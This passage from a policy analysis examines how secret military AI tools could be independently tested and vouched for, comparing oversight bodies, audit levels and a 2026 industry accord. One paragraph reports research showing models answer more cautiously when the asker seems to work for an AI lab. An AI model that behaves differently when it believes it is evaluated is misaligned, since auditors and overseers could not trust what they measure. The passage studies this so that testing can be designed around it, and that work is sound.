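Each alert or report would carry a signed record of the combination that produced it. An inspector with a clearance could compare these records with the agency's own count of alerts and reports. If officers acted on 10,000 alerts in a month and only 9,200 have a valid record, the other 800 came from an untested model or from a machine outside the system. This comparison is essential because an attestation shows that one computer ran the approved model but can't rule out that someone used another computer.

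The inspector could also rerun a random sample of the logged images on a sealed copy of the tested model. If 5 percent of the alerts had come from a different model that gave visibly different results, a sample of 59 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The inspector would need to allow for small rounding differences between machines.

The agency could publish the inspector's main result, such as that the tested combination produced 98 percent of the alerts in a given quarter, without revealing the model, the images or the number of alerts. Outsiders would have to trust the inspector's honesty as well as the cryptography, because they could not see the network themselves.

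Every update breaks the link, since the new model has a new fingerprint and no score. Enclaves could make retesting fairly quick, because both sides would already have agreed on the program and the evaluator could leave an encrypted copy of the test set in place. The link would be weakest on drones and other small devices, whose processors may lack secure hardware. A technician might have to fingerprint the software on those devices before each mission, and the inspector would have to trust the technician.

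## Institutions that could vouch for secret results

After a sealed test, someone with a clearance still has to judge whether the test cases were realistic, and outsiders have to decide whether to believe that person. Diakopoulos (2026) writes in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an audit's value depends on the auditor's independence, access and methods. When the AI is secret, outsiders should ask for more than these three things, because they can't check the auditor's work.

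### What to ask of a reviewer

A reviewer needs a legal right to see the agency's combat records and the vendor's model and logs. An agency that merely invites a reviewer can choose which files the reviewer sees and withdraw the invitation after an unwelcome finding. The reviewer's independence depends on who appoints them, who can dismiss them and who sets their budget.

The reviewer also needs enough technical skill to run a test, or at least to notice that someone else's test was too easy. A verdict covers only the version tested, so the reviewer has to review the system again after updates.

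The panel should publish on a fixed schedule. If publication is optional, officials can press the panel to withhold bad news. Members who disagree should be able to say so in public, because otherwise readers can't tell a three-to-two split from a unanimous decision.

The reviewer's record of reporting bad news matters more than it may seem. Suppose that a share w of all tools work and the reviewer approves a share a of them. Even if every working tool wins approval, the chance that an approved tool works is at most:

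w ÷ a

A reviewer who almost never rejects anything can offer little reassurance. If half of all tools work and the reviewer approves 95 percent, an approved tool has at most a 53 percent chance of working, however expert the staff are. If the reviewer approves 60 percent, the maximum is 83 percent. A high rejection rate doesn't prove that the reviewer is right, since someone could reject tools at random.

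### Physicists and directed-energy weapons

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defense against Soviet missiles. The American Physical Society, a professional association, then set up a group to study whether lasers and particle beams could shoot missiles down. Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate in laser physics, co-chaired the group. Some members worked at government weapons laboratories, and the Pentagon gave the group classified briefings.

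The group finished in the autumn of 1986 and waited about half a year for the government to clear an unclassified report, which appeared in April 1987. It found that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defense, and that even in the best case, learning whether such weapons could be effective would take a decade or more of research. The Pentagon office in charge of the program called the conclusions subjective and too pessimistic.

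The report showed the public how large the gap was without explaining how to build any particular laser. Trained readers could also check part of the reasoning, because the energy needed to burn through a missile's skin can be calculated from public physics. Nobody can make a similar calculation of how many launchers an AI detector should find, so a similar panel on AI would have to ask readers for more trust, or run tests.

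The physicists had no power to demand files, and they did the study only once. A panel like this is better suited to technology that changes slowly than to software that changes every month.

### Two laboratories that check each other

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in a test since 1992, so officials rely on expert judgment about whether the warheads still work. Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories report in writing on whether each type is safe and reliable, and whether they need an explosive test to settle a doubt. Los Alamos and Livermore, which design the nuclear parts, have been rivals since the 1950s, and experts from each assess the other's warheads. The law requires groups of experts, called red teams, to challenge the assessments, and the president must send the directors' reports to Congress.

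A second opinion is most useful when its mistakes are independent of the first's. If each laboratory misses 20 percent of serious faults, and the misses are independent, both will miss the same fault in 4 percent of cases. But both laboratories rely on data from the same old explosions. If those data cause both to miss the same 10 percent of serious faults, and their other misses are independent, the share missed by both rises to about 11 percent. Two teams testing Maven would have a similar problem if they used the same mislabeled images, so each should collect some ground truth of its own.

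The directors' reports are classified, but in 2006 the public got some evidence from JASON, a group of several dozen mostly academic scientists with clearances, which had reviewed the laboratories' secret research on aging plutonium. In its published summary, JASON said that the plutonium parts in most types of warhead had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years, roughly twice the earlier official estimates.

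JASON depends on government contracts. In 2019 the Pentagon let its main contract end, and the group kept going because the agency that runs the nuclear laboratories gave it another. An outside panel for AI would need funding that the agencies under review could not cut off.

### The American oversight board since 2025

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is probably the best American example of outsiders getting a believable answer about a secret program. It has a legal right to agency files and publishes its members' dissents. Its 2014 report found no decisive success in the telephone records program, and the Brennan Center, a policy institute, argues in a court brief that the report was instrumental in Congress's decision to end the program.

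A president can empty the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board by dismissing its members, which is its weakness. The 2004 law that created the board said members served "at the pleasure of the President" and set a quorum of three for many of its tasks, as the court recounts in *Travis LeBlanc v. United States*. Congress rebuilt the board in 2007 with six-year terms and dropped that phrase, but didn't require the president to have a reason for dismissing a member.

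In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's Democratic members. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the removals left the board with one Republican member and unable to open new projects or close existing ones, though its staff could continue approved work. Two of the removed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A district judge ruled in May that the removals were unlawful, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) put that ruling on hold while the government appealed.

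The appeals court later took the case off its argument calendar to await a Supreme Court case about the president's power to remove officials, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The appeal still seemed undecided in mid-November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to protect the board.

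The board still reports on effectiveness. PCLOB's *Events and Press* describes a report on the FBI's process for ranking threats. The report credits the bureau's effort but concludes that the process "lacks rigor and clarity" and that its results don't meaningfully affect where resources go. But the board's one remaining member has seen what happened to the others, and there is no other member to publish a dissent.

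### Review bodies in Britain, Canada and the Netherlands

In 2016, while Parliament debated a surveillance bill, the British government asked David Anderson, a barrister and the independent reviewer of terrorism laws, whether the intelligence agencies needed their powers to collect data in bulk. He chose a small team that included a technical expert and an experienced investigator. They examined about 60 of the agencies' cases, read internal documents and asked whether other methods could have produced the same results. Within a few months, Anderson published a report with short descriptions of many of the cases.

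The team found a proven operational case for three of the four powers and a distinct but not yet proven case for the fourth, large-scale hacking of equipment. The agencies had supplied the case studies, so the review had the same selection problem as the American list of 54. But a reviewer who separates "proven" from "not yet proven" tells the public more than one who endorses everything. The whole review took less time than clearing the physicists' report for release.

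Anderson also recommended a standing panel of technical advisers. It now works with Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose office inspects the agencies. The panel has published an aid for judging whether a use of AI is proportionate, meaning its benefits justify the intrusion on privacy. A tool that doesn't work can't be proportionate, so inspectors have a reason to ask for its error rates. The commissioner's annual report goes to the prime minister, who can remove sensitive passages before publishing it.

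Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, founded in 2019, can see almost any information a government department holds, apart from cabinet secrets. It chooses its own subjects and can follow a case across departments. It has complained publicly about limited access at the country's signals intelligence agency, which suggests that a legal right to information doesn't always give reviewers access to the computer systems that hold it. In early 2026 it announced a review of how security agencies use and govern AI, which will be another process audit if it covers only governance.

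The Dutch Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services has direct access to the agencies' systems, so its staff can search for files without first asking for them. Parliament's lower house helps choose the committee's members. The committee publishes its findings and puts secret details in a classified annex. In 2022 it reported on software that automatically gathers online information about people, and found that the law provided too few safeguards for such tools.

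All three bodies mainly judge whether agencies obey the law, and none is known to have published an accuracy score for a secret AI tool. They show that a government can give permanent outside reviewers deep access and still let them publish criticism. To vouch that a tool works, they would need engineers and a mandate to run tests.

### Deeks's proposals and Patel's replies

Ashley Deeks spent ten years in the State Department's legal office and was a deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022, according to the Miller Center's *The Double Black Box*. In her book, she proposes a statute that would restrict high-risk national security AI and ban AI from nuclear command and control. Agencies would report on high-risk systems much as they now report on covert action, and would have to notify Congress of certain AI decisions. A new joint committee of Congress would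 specialize in AI.

Patel thinks reporting to Congress would improve on current practice but doubts that the old models of reporting fit. Officials can report a covert action because it is a distinct event, but an AI system that supports battlefield command may run all day and produce many outputs. Congress would have to decide which decisions or incidents it wanted to hear about. Patel also asks whether members would need an inventory of systems, case studies or simulations to understand the reports.

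Congress could solve part of this problem by tying notices to tests instead of operations. An agency would send the committees a new version's test score when it put that version into service, and notify them again if measured recall fell below a set level. These are distinct events even if the system runs continuously. The notices would be useful only if someone on the committees could tell a good test from a bad one.

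A joint congressional committee could hire people who can check secret results. But the existing defense committees would probably keep control of military policy and spending, and an agency might ignore a committee that controlled neither. Deeks herself warns that Congress may have little interest in oversight, because both parties see AI as essential to competing with China.

Her third proposal, an expert board, could follow the model of PCLOB, but the events of 2025 are a serious reason not to copy that design unchanged. To protect the board's members from the president, Congress could place it in the legislative branch, as it did with GAO. The board might then face the same disputes over intelligence files that GAO has had for decades.

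Deeks also wants "radical transparency" about why the military uses AI and how it tests its data and trains users. Patel expects little from this because agencies could publish boilerplate. Patel prefers duties imposed by Congress, which has already required officials to consider releasing important opinions of the secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance. The redacted opinions published so far have let outsiders judge whether agencies followed the rules.

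The same court might also examine AI directly. Deeks expects its judges to ask for a system's training data and error rates when an agency relies on AI to justify watching someone. Patel isn't sure they would ask, but says Congress could require disclosure in every application. An official would then have to give an error rate to a judge who could refuse the application.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

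The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests advanced models, mostly under voluntary agreements with their developers. It leads a task force, set up in 2024, in which defense, energy and intelligence agencies study the national security risks of AI. The testers look for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Their methods could also serve a military buyer, who may want a model that scores high on a hacking test.

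In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on 19 benchmarks, and the American models did better on nearly all of them. This is good evidence that the center can measure performance and publish the results, but weaker evidence that it would publish bad results for a tool that another American agency had bought.

Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that in a June order, the government asked developers for a month of access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A month is enough for many automated tests, but testing a commercial model before release would not show how an agency's adapted version performs on secret images.

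### Private auditors and levels of assurance

Private auditors already examine company accounts that the public can't see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar audits for companies that build the most advanced AI. Auditors would see confidential material and publish their conclusions, and each audit would have one of four levels to show how much the auditor had taken on trust.

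At the first level, an auditor spends weeks or a few months on one system, testing it through the company's interface and relying heavily on the company's statements. The second takes at least several months and covers company practices more broadly. Auditors interview staff, repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check statistically whether the audited model matches the one in use. The third is a relationship of several years in which auditors can look inside every model and investigate any concern.

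An auditor at the fourth level could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. They warn that auditors at the lower two can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. A secret program with a billion-dollar contract at stake needs a high level of auditing, but auditors cannot yet go beyond the second level.

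The scale was designed for safety and security, but it would also work for claims about effectiveness. Readers who saw "Recall of 90 percent, first level" would know that the vendor had supplied much of the evidence. Under the proposal, findings also lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true, for example after a change to the model or its surrounding software.

One of its warnings applies directly to military AI. An auditor may approve a company's best-known product but miss a riskier version made for one customer, such as a government agency, or model weights moved to a data center the customer controls. The proposal therefore favors auditing the whole company and recommends that governments write strong audit requirements into defense purchases.

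Another difficulty is that an auditor paid by the company it audits has a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and other ways of paying auditors. They also want a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation. If the agency that bought the tool paid for the audit, the conflict would remain, because the agency also wants a good result.

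In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish. At Anthropic, they would see about as much as the company's own risk teams. The company could remove sensitive or proprietary details, but it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes two skeptics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, said that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expects decisions about what to remove to be political and commercial.

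The models may also behave differently for auditors. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work for an AI laboratory. A tester of a secret language model should therefore make test questions look like ordinary work and mix them with real requests.

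### What the six companies' auditors may see

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now listed as SpaceX, signed an accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. It calls for an outside auditor or evaluator, internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, and oversight by an independent committee of the board, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding," but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation.

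In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord also doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*). Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from formal standards, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

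The published commitments don't mention classified uses. A company can open its own offices to an auditor, but it can't grant a clearance or let anyone onto a government's classified network. The agency would have to approve the auditor and agree that the auditor needs the information. Unless it does, the auditor will see the commercial model and perhaps some company records about government work, but not the secret images, the combat results or the settings that soldiers use.

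Their subject is also different. The December statement concerns auditors who "monitor model safety," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and controls meant to stop models from entering computer systems unexpectedly. A favorable audit under the accord would be almost no help in judging whether a military tool works, because a model that never enters a system unexpectedly could still miss half of the launchers in an image.

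### How the candidates compare

The ratings below are rough judgments of how each body's powers and record, as of December 2026, apply to secret AI. "Testing" means repeated measurement of performance, not repeated inspections.

| Body | Access | Independence | Skill | Testing | Publication | Dissent | Bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's operational test office | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak | Strong |
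| GAO | Partial | Strong | Partial | Weak | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Pentagon inspector general | Partial | Weak | Partial | Weak | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| Panel like the 1987 physicists | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| Nuclear laboratories | Strong | Partial | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong | Unclear |
| PCLOB | Strong | Weak | Partial | Weak | Partial | Weak | Strong |
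| British commissioner | Strong | Strong | Partial | Weak | Partial | Weak | Strong |
| Canadian review agency | Strong | Strong | Partial | Weak | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Dutch review committee | Strong | Strong | Partial | Weak | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| CAISI | Weak | Weak | Strong | Partial | Weak | Weak | Partial |
| Auditors under the accord | Weak | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Weak | Unclear | None yet |

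PCLOB would rate higher on independence and dissent if it had a full board and its members had secure terms. The nuclear laboratories score well on testing without explosions because they test components and run simulations. The foreign review bodies have strong rights to inspect government files, but not necessarily a vendor's model weights.

The bodies that measure best tend to publish least, so pairing one of them with a body that publishes a lot but seldom measures anything might work better than building a new institution. For example, the Pentagon's test office could run hidden tests while GAO checked the records and published a verdict on a fixed date. That would require restoring some of the test office's staff and giving GAO a clear right to see the vendor's logs.

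### Objections

Reviewers who spend years beside the people they review may come to share their views. Edwards calls embedding auditors "an absolute recipe for cultural capture," and Chiodo says it becomes hard to criticize people who have become almost your friends. Secrecy increases this risk because the reviewers can discuss their work with hardly anyone else. Rotating the staff would help, as would a second team that gets credit for finding what the first one missed. But both measures bring in newcomers, who need months to learn a complicated program.

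A published verdict can also help an enemy. An enemy that learns a detector finds few launchers might move its launchers more freely, so a bad score can be more sensitive than a good one. But if an agency publishes only good scores, the enemy can infer that the missing ones are bad. The agency could avoid this by publishing on the same date every year, after a delay long enough to fix the worst faults. It could also report a failure only as "claim not supported," so that the enemy wouldn't learn whether the tool had narrowly failed or was useless.

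Delay is harder to avoid, and it matters because an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues write. The physicists waited half a year because officials had to clear a long report line by line. A short statement in a fixed format should take much less time, because the agency could agree in advance which lines it would publish and then check only the new entries. The review of the test's realism could continue more slowly.

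Too few people have both the technical skill and a security clearance. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, which would be hard to arrange for each of several hundred military AI projects. Reviewers could start with the tools that help choose targets, and draw on university scientists for a few weeks a year, as JASON does. They could also let people without clearances write and check the test software while a smaller cleared group handles the images. The shortage is a reason to review fewer tools but review them properly, and agencies should then not imply that anyone has vouched for the rest.

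### A public statement about a fictional tool

Suppose a reviewer has tested Heron, a fictional program that searches drone video for mobile missile launchers. The public statement might read as follows.

| Line | Text of the statement | What an enemy would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | Heron flags at least 85 percent of launchers and at most 2 in 1,000 other vehicles | What the agency considers good enough |
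| Conditions | Open country and towns, day and night, some launchers hidden | The broad range of the test, but no weak spot |
| Trials | 400 separate launcher sightings and 20,000 other vehicles | Roughly how many examples the agency could collect |
| Result | Claim supported. Heron flagged 86 to 92 percent of launchers and 4 to 12 in 10,000 other vehicles | The average chance that a launcher on camera goes unnoticed |
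| Version | Heron 4.2, with a published fingerprint | How often the agency updates the model, after several statements |
| Expiry | At the next change to the model, or on June 30, 2027 | When the agency may retest, and so when new tactics might work longest |
| Not tested | Crews' decisions and harm to civilians | Very little |
| Dissent | One of five reviewers thought one condition had too few trials | That a weak spot may exist, but not where |

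These ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from 356 launchers found out of 400 and 14 false alarms among 20,000 vehicles. They show the public how uncertain the result is and give an enemy slightly less information than the exact counts would.

Readers could use the statement to check other claims. If one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher, 89 percent recall and 7 false alarms per 10,000 vehicles mean that about 56 percent of Heron's alerts would be correct. An official who said that nearly all of them were correct would have to show that launchers were much more common where Heron was used.

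Heron could still have a serious weakness that the average doesn't show. The 356 launchers it found might consist of 329 of the 346 in the open (95 percent) and 27 of the 54 under netting (50 percent). If an enemy hid 80 percent of its launchers under netting, Heron would then find only about 59 percent of the total. Publishing the two rates would show the enemy exactly how much netting helps.

The reviewer could instead add to the conditions line that fewer than a fifth of the launchers were hidden. This would reveal little to an enemy, who already knows that hiding launchers may help. The public would learn that the score comes mostly from easier cases, and Congress would know to ask for the score on hidden launchers in a closed session.
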